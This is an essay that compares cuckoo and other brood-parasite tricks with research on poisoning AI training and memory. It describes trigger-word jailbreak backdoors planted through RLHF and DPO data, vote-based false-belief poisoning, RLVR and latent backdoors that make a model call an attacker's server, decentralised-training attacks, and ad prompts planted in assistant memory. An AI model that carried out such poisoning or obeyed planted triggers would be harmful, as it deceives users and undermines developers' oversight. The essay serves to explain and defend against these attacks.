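The calculation somewhat underestimates the benefit of learning, because a parent that rejects her own brood also saves the work of raising it. The value of $b$ above which learning is worthwhile would fall to half of $V$ if $b$ were entirely saved work, but would stay at $V$ if $b$ were only the chance to nest again, since a misimprinted parent would reject her replacement brood too. The true threshold should lie between the two, which is still hard to reach for a host whose nest the cuckoo has already emptied.

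Eggs are different because a novice whose clutch includes a cuckoo egg learns both types. She may accept cuckoo eggs afterwards, but she doesn't reject her own, so she does no worse than a bird that accepts everything. Rejecting an egg also benefits the host much more than rejecting a chick. In Japan in 1989, none of the 11 nests where warblers accepted a cuckoo egg produced any young warblers. When researchers removed the cuckoo egg, 7 of 12 nests succeeded, with an average of 2.7 young each.

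By the same reasoning, hosts should be more likely to learn to recognize their chicks when the parasite grows up beside them, as many cowbirds do. Yet most of these hosts accept the parasite too. Lawes and Marthews (2003), in *When will rejection of parasite nestlings by hosts*, modeled such cases and found that learning benefits hosts only if few of their chicks survive beside the parasite, parasitism is common and clutches are large. Real hosts seldom meet all these conditions. Enough of their own young often survive that mistakes would do more harm than the parasite does.

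Grim objects that Lotem's model applies only to hosts that have to learn, and many may not. Some hosts also do reject chicks. Large-billed gerygones, small Australian birds, accept the eggs of the little bronze-cuckoo but remove the living chicks from the nest. Grim's earlier paper, *The evolution of nestling discrimination by hosts of parasitic birds* (2006), attributes the rarity of chick rejection to the "rarer enemy effect". Hosts that reject most parasitic eggs hardly ever meet a parasitic chick, so their response to chicks has little chance to evolve. The gerygones fit this explanation well, since they let the eggs hatch and therefore do meet the chicks.

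Both explanations could be right for different hosts. Lotem's argument applies to a parent that learns from its first brood. A host could still use an inborn rule, or one that ignores the chick's appearance, such as abandoning a nest when raising the young takes too long. An article in Africa – Birds & Birding suggests another way that superb fairy-wrens, which sometimes desert cuckoo chicks, might avoid the problem. They breed in groups, so a novice is less likely to be raising young without experienced birds around.

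### Coots that reject their own young

American coot parents can learn to recognize the wrong chicks as their own. These water birds often lay eggs in each other's nests, and to a human the foreign chicks look just like the host's. A coot lays about nine eggs, which hatch over three to ten days, and the first chicks to hatch are normally the host's own.

Shizuka and Lyon (2010), in *Coots Use Hatch Order to Learn to Recognize and Reject Conspecific*, tested whether parents use those first chicks as a reference. *How to learn to recognize conspecific brood parasitic offspring* (2020) describes the design. The researchers collected eggs from nests in British Columbia shortly before they hatched, kept each egg in its own mesh pouch in an incubator, put coloured tags on the chicks and returned them to nests within a day. On the first day of hatching, some parents received only their own chicks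 and others received only foreign ones. From the second day on, all parents received both own and foreign chicks of matching ages, and the foreign chicks at each nest came from one other family.

Coot parents that had started with their own chicks discriminated against foreign ones, and starting with foreign chicks led parents to discriminate against their own. The researchers filmed parents attacking chicks. Because the later chicks were of the same age, the result cannot be due to foreign chicks hatching last and being smaller.

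The researchers also gave parents one chick of each kind at the start. According to Science News, the parents' own chicks and the foreign chicks then fared equally well. The mixed reference made the parents tolerate both, much as a mixed clutch is supposed to do to a novice warbler. This protected their own young from rejection but also let the foreign ones stay.

Coots can learn to recognize their own chicks from the first to hatch, because hatching order is a good guide in a natural nest. A coot that lays in another's nest usually does so after the owner has started laying, so her chick hatches later. Common cuckoo chicks hatch early, so a host that used this rule would learn the wrong chick. The University of California, Santa Cruz, where Shizuka and Lyon worked, makes the same point about cowbirds and adds that coots learn their chicks again each year.

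Because coots learn again each year, a bad start does damage for only one season, whereas the parent in Lotem's argument stays wrong for life. But a coot also discards a good reference every year and risks replacing it with a bad one. The 2020 work modelled both effects and concluded that differences in breeding success do not fully explain why coots start again. Constraints from their mating system or genetics may also matter.

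### Making a lesson stick

Some exploiters change how strongly the animal learns from examples without changing the examples themselves. In 2013, Geraldine Wright and colleagues trained honeybees to associate a floral scent with sugar water. When the sugar water contained caffeine at concentrations like those in coffee and citrus nectar, about three times as many bees remembered the scent a day later. Caffeine also strengthened the response of brain cells that bees use to learn smells. Nectar contained too little caffeine for the bitter taste to drive the bees away.

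The bee has correctly learned that the flower contains sugar, but it may still overvalue the flower. Margaret Couvillon and colleagues reported in 2015 that bees drinking caffeinated sugar water came back more often than bees drinking plain sugar water of the same strength, and recruited more nestmates to it. They also kept returning to the feeder after it was empty. The plant gains visits while using few extra resources. A colony may lose little if the nectar is decent, but it loses more if the caffeine keeps its foragers at a poor flower when better ones are nearby.

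A caterpillar can act on its guards in a similar way. Caterpillars of the Japanese oakblue butterfly produce sugary drops that ants drink, and the ants stay close and attack the caterpillars' enemies. Biologists had long described this as a fair trade of food for protection. In 2015, Masaru Hojo and colleagues found that ants that had drunk the secretion walked less, had less dopamine in their brains, and reacted more aggressively when a caterpillar pushed out a pair of small tentacles. A drug that depletes dopamine also reduced the movement of other ants.

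Dopamine is involved in insect learning, but this experiment measured movement and aggression, so it is weaker evidence about learning than the work on bees. The ants' changed behaviour may also benefit them if the caterpillar is a reliable source of food. But this change keeps them beside one caterpillar, so they have fewer chances to find out what else is on the tree.

Caffeine keeps a bee from other flowers in the same way. In both cases, the exploiter reduces the experience that could correct what the victim has learned. A cuckoo chick removes that experience completely when it empties the nest, so a first-time parent that learned from it would have no other chick for comparison. A warbler with a cuckoo egg can still compare it with her own eggs, and an older warbler may remember her eggs from last year.

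Good examples are less useful if the learner cannot tell them from bad ones. The coots that began with both kinds of chick had good examples and still accepted the foreign young. Coots normally avoid this problem by learning from the chicks that hatch first, and some fairy-wrens start even earlier, calling to their embryos before a cuckoo has hatched. A developer who suspects that outsiders have planted comparisons in preference data similarly needs a portion of the data whose origin is known.

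## Attackers who corrupt feedback and preference data

Poisoned training data can resemble either a warbler's mixed clutch or a nest with only a cuckoo chick in it. Someone who plants one comparison in 200 supplies a tiny part of the evidence overall, but may supply all the evidence about one word or claim. A paid annotator, a person who votes on a chatbot's answers, or a volunteer on a shared training project could do this. The owner of a website can do something similar to a single user's assistant.

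### An annotator with a secret word

Companies that want a harmless model pay people to write provocative prompts and choose the less harmful of two answers. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) considers a dishonest annotator who ends some prompts with a secret word, such as "SUDO", and chooses the more harmful answer to them. The aim is to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The finished model would refuse dangerous requests unless they included the secret word.

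Rando and Tramèr simulated the annotator by altering a public collection of about 42,500 comparisons from Anthropic. They added the word to a random share of the prompts, swapped the labels on those comparisons, and trained reward models built on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2. The table shows how often each reward model scored the less harmful answer higher.

| Comparisons altered | 7 billion, no trigger | 7 billion, trigger | 13 billion, no trigger | 13 billion, trigger |
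|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

Altering 0.5% of the comparisons (212) cut accuracy on prompts with the trigger from 75% to 44%, averaged over the two sizes. The reward model therefore scored the harmful answer higher in about 56% of these cases, and in about 72% when 5% of the comparisons were altered. Accuracy without the trigger hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. The choice of trigger word made little difference, and even a dollar sign worked.

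The 0.5% figure understates the attacker's control. Honest annotators have no reason to end a prompt with "SUDO", so every comparison that contained the word came from the attacker. The other 99.5% of comparisons contained plenty of evidence about harmful answers but none about the word. On triggered prompts, the reward model was therefore in much the same position as the first-time parent in Lotem's argument, whose only chick is a cuckoo.

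### Why the final model is harder to corrupt

A corrupted reward model matters only if training passes its errors on to the language model, and this proved much harder than corrupting the reward model. Rando and Tramèr had to alter about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, before the trigger made the final model's answers clearly more harmful. Altering 3% was enough only if they ran reinforcement learning for two passes instead of one, or limited the attack to a single topic, murder.

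The annotator has less control during reinforcement learning, because they labelled the answers that the reward model learned from but not the new ones that the language model writes. Developers in this set-up reuse the prompts, so the triggered ones come up again. But training can only reinforce a harmful answer if the model happens to write one.

As a made-up example, suppose that a model which has already learned to refuse writes a harmful answer one time in 500. If it answered 212 triggered prompts once each, it would probably write no harmful answers. With 2,100 prompts, it would write about four, and the corrupted reward model could start to reinforce them. The number of prompts can't be the whole explanation, because two passes at 3% poisoning gave the model more triggered prompts than one pass at 5%, but produced a weaker backdoor. How strongly the reward model prefers harmful answers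 probably matters too, since it barely favours them at low poisoning rates.

Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF copes well with bad labels because honest annotators already disagree so often, but they did not test this. They assume that no one checks the labels and that the same person writes a prompt and ranks the answers to it.

Later work confirms that reinforcement learning resists this kind of poison, but also shows how an attacker could get around that resistance. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned both the reward model's comparisons and the examples that first teach the language model to follow instructions, using Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Altering about 90 of the examples that teach refusal, or 2%, made the model comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger.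 Reinforcement learning with a clean reward model then reduced compliance to almost zero.

Altering 5% of the reward model's comparisons, without touching the earlier examples, also achieved almost nothing. But when Sanderson and colleagues altered both, using the same trigger, the backdoor survived in the larger models, though not in the smallest. This fits the explanation that harmful answers are usually too rare to reinforce. The earlier examples make the model more likely to write one when it sees the trigger, and the corrupted reward model then rewards it.

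The same combination may explain why 5% was enough for Rando and Tramèr. For simplicity, they had also left the altered comparisons in the data for the first stage, although they say the attack works without them there. A developer who tests for poison one stage at a time could conclude that reinforcement learning has removed a backdoor that is only dormant. The two stages must share a trigger, however. When their triggers differed, neither had much effect after reinforcement learning.

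Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO). This trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, making it more likely to write the preferred answer and less likely to write the other. The model learns directly from the answers the attacker labelled, so it no longer has to write a harmful answer by chance first. As this would suggest, DPO gave much less protection. Sanderson and colleagues found that altering 2% of the comparisons, with no other poison, was enough to make the trigger work on every test prompt. If they also altered 0.5% of the refusal examples, 1% of the comparisons was enough.

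### How many labels an attacker must flip

In these experiments the attackers altered comparisons at random, though a careful attacker would choose the most useful ones. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) works out the smallest number of labels an attacker would have to flip to make DPO produce a particular model. The attacker in this analysis can only swap the preferred and rejected answers in existing comparisons, and can't add a trigger or write new comparisons.

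They studied a simplified kind of model, in which the probability of each answer depends on a weighted sum of fixed features. Training adjusts the weights, and each comparison pulls them in some direction. Flipping a label changes that comparison's pull by a fixed amount, whatever the weights are at the time. The attacker needs a set of flips whose changes add up to cancel the pull of the honest data away from the target. If $g$ is that pull at the target weights and $\beta$ is a training setting that scales the effect of each comparison, the number of flips $F$ must satisfy

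$$F \ge \frac{\lVert g \rVert}{2\beta}$$

because no single flip can change the pull by more than $2\beta$. For example, if $\beta$ is 0.1 and the pull has a strength of 40, the attacker needs at least 200 flips. This is a minimum and may not be enough, since the available flips may not add up to a change in the right direction. Finding the best set is also a hard computational problem in general, although Yang and colleagues give two methods that work under certain conditions.

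The pull $g$ is a sum over all the comparisons. If a developer doubles the honest data and the new comparisons are like the old ones, $g$ roughly doubles, and so does the minimum number of flips. Yang and colleagues cite a similar earlier result for attackers who add comparisons instead of flipping them. The attacker in this case is more like the parasite of a warbler with a mixed clutch, because the attacker supplies only part of the evidence and honest comparisons about the same questions work against the attack.

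The analysis assumes the attacker knows a great deal, including the whole dataset and the features the model uses. It is exact only for the simplified model. In an ordinary language model, the effect of a flipped label changes during training, so the best flips are harder to work out in advance.

### An ordinary user with a vote button

Many chatbots let users give an answer a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and developers may train later versions on these votes. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) asked what one user could do with only prompts and votes. Such a user can't write the answers that enter the training data, but can ask the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then give it a thumbs up whenever it chooses the false one.

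The random choice matters because votes can only strengthen something the model says, and they would teach it little if it always made the false statement. The researchers hoped what the model learned from this odd prompt would carry over to ordinary questions on the same subject.

The attack was tested on Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, using a training method that learns from individual votes instead of comparisons. The test used an invented animal called a wag. Of the 2,000 votes in the training set, 200 came from the attacker and the rest from a public collection of ordinary feedback. Before training, the model favoured the invented description of a wag over an innocent answer in about 5% of two-choice questions. After training, it did so in 51%, or in 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the question. An attacker who could write the answers directly would have reached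 97%.

The researchers then tried false financial news, such as a 9% fall in the US stock market in one day. With 2,000 ordinary votes in the training set, adding 1,000 from the attacker raised the share of questions on which the model favoured the false headline from 27% to 85%. With 10,000 ordinary votes, adding 1,000 from the attacker raised the share from 32% to 73%. The model's scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who relied on such tests would not have noticed the attack.

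These percentages describe which of two statements the model rated as more probable, and a user who asks an open question may never see the false one. One user can change the model's answers for everyone, but Hilel, Bhagwat and colleagues report in a later poster, also titled *LLM Hypnosis*, that in their tests the planted claims appeared in only 11% of freely written answers about wags and 8% of those about the news.

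The attack also worked on computer code. The attacker voted for programs that skip a standard security check when they connect to a website, and the model came to favour the unsafe version in 53% of tests, up from at most 3%. But this took far more votes. The attacker supplied 2,000 of the 5,000 votes in the training set, although Hilel and colleagues mention only a few hundred when they discuss the result.

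No ordinary vote in the wag experiment was about wags, so the attacker supplied all the evidence about them. Much the same was true of the false headlines, which explains why thousands of votes on other subjects gave so little protection. It also explains why these results differ from the theory of label flipping, where the honest data cover the same questions as the attack. The code experiment may have needed so many votes because the model had presumably been trained on a lot of safe code before the attack.

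Hilel and colleagues are cautious about what this means for real chatbots. They tested one small model on a few claims, and companies seldom reveal how they process votes, so some may already filter out this kind of feedback. A popular service would also have far more than 10,000 ordinary votes to dilute the attacker's. However, the 2026 version of *LLM Hypnosis* finds the same effect with DPO, so it does not depend on one training method. According to the poster, GPT-5 produced the false statement 43% of the time when given the attack prompt, which would give an attacker enough to vote on. Votes can also affect deployed models. Hilel and colleagues point out that OpenAI said in 2025 that training on user feedback had made one of its models too flattering.

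### Problems that reward the wrong behaviour

Training on problems with checkable answers uses no votes or preference labels. An attacker can still contribute problems, because developers often take them from public collections. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Backdoors in RLVR* with mathematics, science and programming tasks, where a program gives the reward.

Each of the attacker's prompts combined an ordinary problem with a harmful request, worded so that a refusal would end the response before it reached the problem's answer. A model that refused got no reward, while one that complied and then solved the problem got the full reward. The checking program graded the answers correctly but didn't check the rest of the response.

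Guo and colleagues added 200 such prompts to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems, or about 2%. They trained five models on each kind of task and gave them new harmful requests with the trigger. On average, the share of harmful responses rose from 14% before training to 69% after. Models trained only on clean problems stayed at about 15% with the same trigger, so the trigger's wording alone did not cause the increase. The attack barely changed how the models responded to harmful requests without the trigger, or how well they solved ordinary problems.

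About 200 prompts were enough, regardless of the size of the training set. As with the annotator's secret word, honest contributors never used the trigger, so adding more of their problems did not counter it. The model's earlier safety training worked against the attack, but the new training did not reinforce it. The trigger is a long set of instructions, which makes it easier to notice than a single word. Guo and colleagues also tried to plant a backdoor through RLHF by poisoning both the reward model and the prompts. RLHF was the least effective of the three training methods they compared, which agrees with what Rando and Tramèr found.

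An attacker may not need to touch the reinforcement learning data. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) planted examples, at an earlier stage of training, of the model sending the user's question to an outside server and using the reply. After learning from these examples, the models called the server in at most 0.2% of their responses. After ordinary reinforcement learning on clean problems, the rate rose to between 40% and 98% on the training problems and between 13% and 30% on unfamiliar questions. It rose because the attacker's server gave correct answers, so responses that called it scored better than the model's own attempts.

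This seems to contradict Sanderson and colleagues, who found that clean training suppressed a planted behaviour. The results differ because a reward for harmlessness penalises a backdoor that produces harmful answers, while a reward for correct answers favours a backdoor that produces them. Clean data added after the behaviour is planted protects a model only if that behaviour lowers the model's score.

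The attacker benefits because the server receives every question the model sends and can put extra text in its replies. When the replies included an advertisement for one brand of 3D printer, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B learned to copy it. Its mentions of the brand rose from 7% to 68% on questions about which printer to buy, even when it did not call the server. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 also learned to call the server but refused to copy the advertisement. The server's correct answers, like the sugar in caffeinated nectar, are a real benefit that keeps the learner coming back to a source that also serves another party's interests.

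The attack works only if the model has internet access during training, the attacker keeps the server running, and there are enough planted examples to start with. In one run with fewer planted examples, reinforcement learning did not amplify the behaviour.

### Strangers who help to train a model

In decentralised training, people who may not know each other pool their computers to train models. In one common arrangement, each participant's model writes answers to a set of problems and shares them with the other models, which learn from the best answers. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) showed in *Hail to the Thief* that a dishonest participant can use these answers to teach the other models unwanted behaviour.

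The training method they attacked compares the answers to each problem with one another. If answer $i$ gets a reward $r_i$, and the answers in its group have a mean reward $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, then training strengthens or weakens every word of the answer according to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose a group has 12 answers. The attacker wrote three, all correct but containing the same irrelevant phrase. Of the nine honest answers, three are correct and six are wrong. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are both 0.5, so $A_i$ is 1 for each correct answer and −1 for each wrong one. Training strengthens words that appear in both kinds of answer when the answer is correct and weakens them when it is wrong. The attacker's phrase appears only in correct answers, so training always strengthens it.

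In the experiments, one participant in four was dishonest, and the models were small (1.5 billion parameters). Within about 40 rounds of training, nearly all of the honest models' answers included the planted phrase "All hail to the thief". Another attack taught them that 2 + 2 = 5, with a success rate of about 90%. A third made them load a software library of the attacker's choice in more than half of their programs. In each case, answers with the planted content could still earn the reward.

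The share of evidence the attacker supplied made a clear difference. When all participants answered the same problems, each group of answers included honest ones as well as the attacker's, and the attack failed if the attacker supplied only a very small share. In the other arrangement, each participant answered different problems and supplied every answer in a group, and the attack still worked almost as well with a lower share of dishonest participants. The two tests planted different content, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that honest answers to the same problem provide some protection.

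An honest majority is not enough on its own, since three of the four participants in these experiments were honest. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) assumes that most of the participants around each node are honest, but also has them screen what they receive. (How well screening and similar defences work is a separate question.)

Participants can also split a single model, so that each holds some of its layers. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) considers an attacker who holds a middle section and never sees the model's input or output text. Misimprinting is a poor comparison because it misleads the learner with false evidence, whereas this attacker controls part of the learner itself, as if a cuckoo could alter some of the warbler's brain cells.

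### Websites that add to an assistant's memory

Many AI assistants save notes about a user, such as a preferred writing style, and use them in later conversations. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were trying to put advertising in these notes. Its security researchers examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found more than 50 different prompts written for this purpose, from 31 companies in industries including health, finance and law.

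Most of the companies used a button labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking it opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains the request the user expects, to summarize the page, and a second request to remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts also included paragraphs of marketing copy. The companies were all real businesses, including a security vendor, and free tools for making such buttons were already available.

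Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they worked. It says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported earlier. The finding is still good evidence that ordinary companies will try to influence an assistant when it costs them almost nothing, whereas the attacks on training data described so far are researchers' experiments.

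A successful prompt of this kind changes the assistant's stored notes rather than its trained weights, so it affects only the user who clicked. A poisoned reward model can affect everyone who uses the models trained with it. Some AI agents, however, keep a memory that is shared between users. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* describes an attacker who plants false records in such a memory only by asking the agent questions.

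A company that plants a note in an assistant's memory may be the only source of what that memory holds about the company, but the assistant has still learned about the company and its competitors in training. The note is also much easier to remove than a learned preference. Users of most assistants can read the saved notes and delete any they don't recognise, although they first need a reason to look.

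## Keeping intruders out and rejecting suspects

A user who notices a planted note in an assistant's memory can delete it in seconds, but reed warblers may lose some of their own eggs when they remove a cuckoo's. They therefore do better if the cuckoo never gets to lay. *Uncovering Dangerous Cheats*, a study of how hosts recognise adult brood parasites, argues that later defences benefit a host less than earlier ones. Even so, it notes, biologists have studied nest defence much less than egg rejection.

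### Guarding the nest

Reed warblers mob cuckoos near their nests. They come close, snap their bills, give rasping calls and sometimes attack. Davies reports that they mob hawks only from a safe distance, and that they stop attacking cuckoos once their young have left the nest and are no longer at risk from them. Their response therefore seems to be specific to cuckoos. At Wicken Fen, mobbing cut the risk of parasitism to about a quarter at nests near trees, where cuckoos can hide and watch the hosts. The noise also attracts neighbours, and Thorogood and Davies cite experiments in which 30% more pairs mobbed a cuckoo after watching their neighbours do so.

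Superb fairy-wrens appear to learn which bird to mob. In *Learned recognition of brood parasitic cuckoos in the superb fairy-wren Malurus cyaneus* (2012), Langmore, Feeney and colleagues showed fairy-wrens a freeze-dried bronze-cuckoo and a harmless honeyeater at four sites around Canberra. At the two sites where cuckoos were common, the birds mobbed the cuckoo intensely and gave a whining call that seems to summon the rest of the group. At the two where cuckoos were rare, they reacted to it much as they did to the honeyeater. The sites were so close together that the birds probably interbreed, so a genetic difference is unlikely. At sites that currently had no cuckoos, birds that had met cuckoos before mobbed the specimen much more than naive birds did.

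Some songbirds in the weaver family build nests with long entrance tubes, which may make it hard for a cuckoo to get in. Davies cautions that the tubes may not have evolved against cuckoos, because they could equally keep out other weavers looking for a nest to lay in.

In experiments that Davies describes, reed warblers were more likely to reject a model egg if researchers added it at dawn, when the warblers lay, than in the afternoon, when they are more often away. They were also more likely to reject it after seeing a stuffed cuckoo on the nest. A cuckoo that lays in the afternoon and leaves within ten seconds therefore avoids both an attack and a closer inspection of the eggs. *Female Cuckoo Calls Deceive Their Hosts by Evoking Nest-Leaving Behavior* describes another trick, a call from the female that makes hosts leave the nest.

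The common cuckoo also looks like a sparrowhawk, which eats small birds. A warbler that flies up to a hawk, mistaking it for a cuckoo, may be killed, whereas the opposite mistake may lose it one brood. According to *Uncovering Dangerous Cheats*, the hawk-like barring on the cuckoo's underside makes reed warblers less likely to mob it, but has no such effect on great reed warblers, which are larger.

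*Color plumage polymorphism and predator mimicry in brood parasites* found that great reed warblers could tell grey cuckoos from sparrowhawks but not reddish-brown cuckoos from kestrels. They still attacked the reddish-brown cuckoos, though less often than the grey ones. The researchers found one reddish-brown female dead beneath a warbler's nest. Red-backed shrikes also attack cuckoos despite their resemblance to birds of prey, as Krausová, Veselý and colleagues (2022) report in *Red‐backed shrike (Lanius collurio) versus common cuckoo (Cuculus canorus)*. Shrikes used to be among the cuckoo's most common hosts, but cuckoo chicks have become scarce in their nests in central Europe. The attacks may be one reason, though there are other explanations.

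### When rejecting an egg pays

A cuckoo that gets past these defences leaves an egg that may closely resemble the warblers' own. The warblers then need an acceptance threshold, the degree of mismatch above which they reject an egg. Lowering the threshold makes them less likely to keep a cuckoo's egg but more likely to throw out their own odd-looking eggs.

Davies sets out a calculation, which he made with Michael Brooke and Alex Kacelnik in 1996, of when it is worth trying to reject a well-matched egg. Warblers that accept every egg keep all four of their own if no cuckoo has laid in the nest, and end up with nothing if one has. If cuckoos parasitise a fraction $p$ of nests, these warblers keep an average of

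$$\text{accept} = 4(1-p)$$

Warblers that try to reject the cuckoo's egg pick the wrong egg 30% of the time. A parasitised nest has three of their own eggs left, and they lose all of them when they make this mistake, because the cuckoo stays. The other 70% of the time, they remove the cuckoo's egg but crack an average of half an egg of their own, which leaves 2.5. They therefore keep an average of 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 of their own eggs in a parasitised nest.

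The calculation assumes that they also make mistakes in 30% of unparasitised nests, and each such mistake costs them 1.2 eggs. Their average there is (0.7 × 4) + (0.3 × 2.8), which Davies rounds to 3.6. Over all nests, warblers that reject keep

$$\text{reject} = 1.75p + 3.6(1-p)$$

Rejecting is better when $1.75p$ is greater than $0.4(1-p)$, or when $p$ is above about 19%. Without the rounding, the threshold would be 17%. The simpler formula of Lotem and colleagues gives 12.5% for the same error rate, mainly because it leaves out the cracked eggs.

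| Nests that cuckoos parasitise | Own eggs kept by accepting | Own eggs kept by rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (Wicken Fen, 2012) | 3.96 | 3.58 |
| 6% (Britain as a whole, 1980s) | 3.76 | 3.49 |
| 24% (Wicken Fen, 1985) | 3.04 | 3.16 |
| 100% (a cuckoo has certainly laid) | 0 | 1.75 |

Reed warblers should therefore accept a well-matched egg most of the time. Davies reports that they accepted 97% of well-matched model eggs and 81% of real cuckoo eggs. The parasitism rate at Wicken Fen in 1985 was above the threshold, but the table shows that rejecting would have gained the warblers only about a tenth of an egg per nest, so accepting was not a serious mistake.

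Rejecting a foreign egg can endanger the host's own eggs, even when the foreign egg is easy to see. Thorogood and Davies examined 17 cases from 1985 and 1986 in which warblers threw out model eggs. In 8 of them, at least one of the warblers' own eggs was also damaged or missing.

### What changes a warbler's mind

The calculation uses the average risk for all nests, but a warbler that has just seen a cuckoo on its own nest has reason to think its risk is higher. Thorogood and Davies report that in 1985 and 1986, reed warblers rejected 1 of 25 well-matched model eggs when they had seen no cuckoo, and 9 of 23 (39%) when researchers had first put a stuffed cuckoo on the nest. Davies's earlier review gives the second figure as 56%, but the increase is large either way.

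If the sight of a cuckoo proved that it had laid, all the warblers should have rejected an egg. But cuckoos sometimes visit a nest only to inspect it, and a warbler may mistake a hawk for a cuckoo. The value of a sighting therefore depends on how common cuckoos are. Suppose that warblers see what looks like a cuckoo at 30% of parasitised nests and at 10% of the others. If cuckoos parasitise 24% of nests, a warbler that has had such a sighting faces a risk of

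$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.24}{0.3 \times 0.24 + 0.1 \times 0.76} \approx 49\%$$

This is far above the 19% threshold, so the warbler should reject the egg. If cuckoos parasitise only 4% of nests, the risk after the same sighting is 11%, and the warbler should still accept. The sighting rates are invented, but the birds' behaviour changed in the same direction. By 1997, when cuckoos parasitised only a few per cent of the nests at Wicken Fen, seeing a model cuckoo no longer made the warblers more likely to reject an egg. In experiments there in 2013 and 2014, seeing a model at their own nest made them more likely to reject only if they had also seen one on a neighbour's territory and heard recorded alarm calls.

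As cuckoos declined, the warblers rejected fewer of the model eggs that looked clearly unlike their own. The rejection rate fell from about 75% of nests in the mid-1980s to 25% in 1997 and 19% in 2012. Mobbing declined as well, from 96% of pairs in the 1980s to less than half in 2012. The warblers mobbed jays, which rob nests, about as often as before, so they had not simply become less aggressive.

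Davies argues that such a fast decline must come mainly from individual birds adjusting their behaviour rather than from genetic change, and so do Thorogood and Davies. Thorogood and Davies point out that the change over three decades is no larger than the variation among warblers within a single year, as local risk rises and falls. However, when they looked only at 1985 and 1986, to rule out other differences between the decades, the link between local risk and rejection was similar but no longer statistically significant.

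Comparisons between places support their view. *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism* reports that warblers rejected model eggs least often at two Welsh reedbeds without cuckoos and most often at Wicken Fen. The rejection rate was in between at a third reedbed, where cuckoos were often nearby but parasitised no nests that year.

Hosts can also delay rejecting a foreign egg. In *Divergent Egg‐Rejection Strategies Between Laying and Incubation Periods in the Green‐Backed Tit*, Ye and Yang (2026) put a plain white egg into each of 16 tit nests in south-western China during laying. The tits accepted all 16 eggs until their clutches were complete, then rejected 15 during incubation. The female covers her eggs with moss while she is laying, probably to hide them from predators, so she may not see the foreign egg until she uncovers them. The delay does little harm,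 because a foreign egg does not endanger the others until it hatches.

### Giving up on a chick without recognising it

Reed warblers accept any chick in the nest, but some stop feeding a cuckoo before it is ready to leave. In one Czech population they deserted about 15% of cuckoo chicks. *Nestling discrimination without recognition* suggested that parents might desert a chick that demanded more food than a normal brood. *Experimental evidence for chick discrimination without recognition in a brood parasite host* (Grim, 2006) tested this against the explanations that parents give up after a certain time or that they desert any chick that is alone.

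He swapped broods of different ages between warbler nests, so that some parents had to care for chicks four or five days longer than they otherwise would have, and others for less time. Each nest had either one chick or four. Even over the longer period, a single chick needs less than half as much food as an average brood, so if exhaustion caused desertion, parents should have deserted mainly the broods of four. If they objected to a lone chick, they should have deserted single chicks regardless of the time. The length of care explained the results, and neither exhaustion nor an objection to lone chicks did.

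All the chicks in the experiment were reed warblers, so the parents were not responding to a cuckoo's appearance or voice. The sudden change of chicks can't explain the desertions either, because they usually came three to six days after the swap, and no parents deserted when the new chicks were older than their own. But there were few desertions, and Grim stopped adding nests after six to limit how many chicks starved.

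A time limit works because a warbler brood leaves the nest after 11 or 12 days, while a cuckoo chick stays for about 18. Parents that give up between those times will hardly ever desert their own young, and they don't need to know what a cuckoo looks like. A cuckoo chick can't easily leave sooner, because it has to grow much larger than a warbler. But the limit saves the hosts only the last part of the work of raising a cuckoo. By then they have already lost their own brood, and they desert only about 15% of cuckoo chicks.

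Superb fairy-wrens act much earlier and more often. According to the University of Cambridge's *Cuckoos*, they desert the chicks of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo at 40% of nests. The female stops feeding the chick and starts to build a new nest. One cue is a lone chick, since a fairy-wren brood usually has three or four. A begging call that sounds wrong also makes desertion more likely.

Being alone in the nest is a less reliable sign that a chick is a cuckoo than staying there too long, because a fairy-wren's own brood can also shrink to one chick. Langmore and colleagues note that fairy-wrens sometimes desert their own young by mistake. Females that have already raised a brood make fewer such errors, and fairy-wrens also take into account whether adult cuckoos are in the area.

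### Guarding a data set

A developer who collects preference data can also keep intruders out, first by choosing who may contribute. To vet paid annotators, the developer can include some comparisons with known answers and drop people who get too many wrong. This would catch careless annotators more easily than dishonest ones. The annotator Rando and Tramèr imagined, who plants a secret word, could pass by labeling everything else honestly.

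Limiting what each person can do, much as an entrance tube limits access to a nest, may be more effective. If the developer had another annotator, chosen at random, rank the answers to each prompt instead of the prompt's writer, the attacker could still plant the word but could no longer choose the labels that go with it. Two accomplices among 200 annotators would rarely receive each other's prompts.

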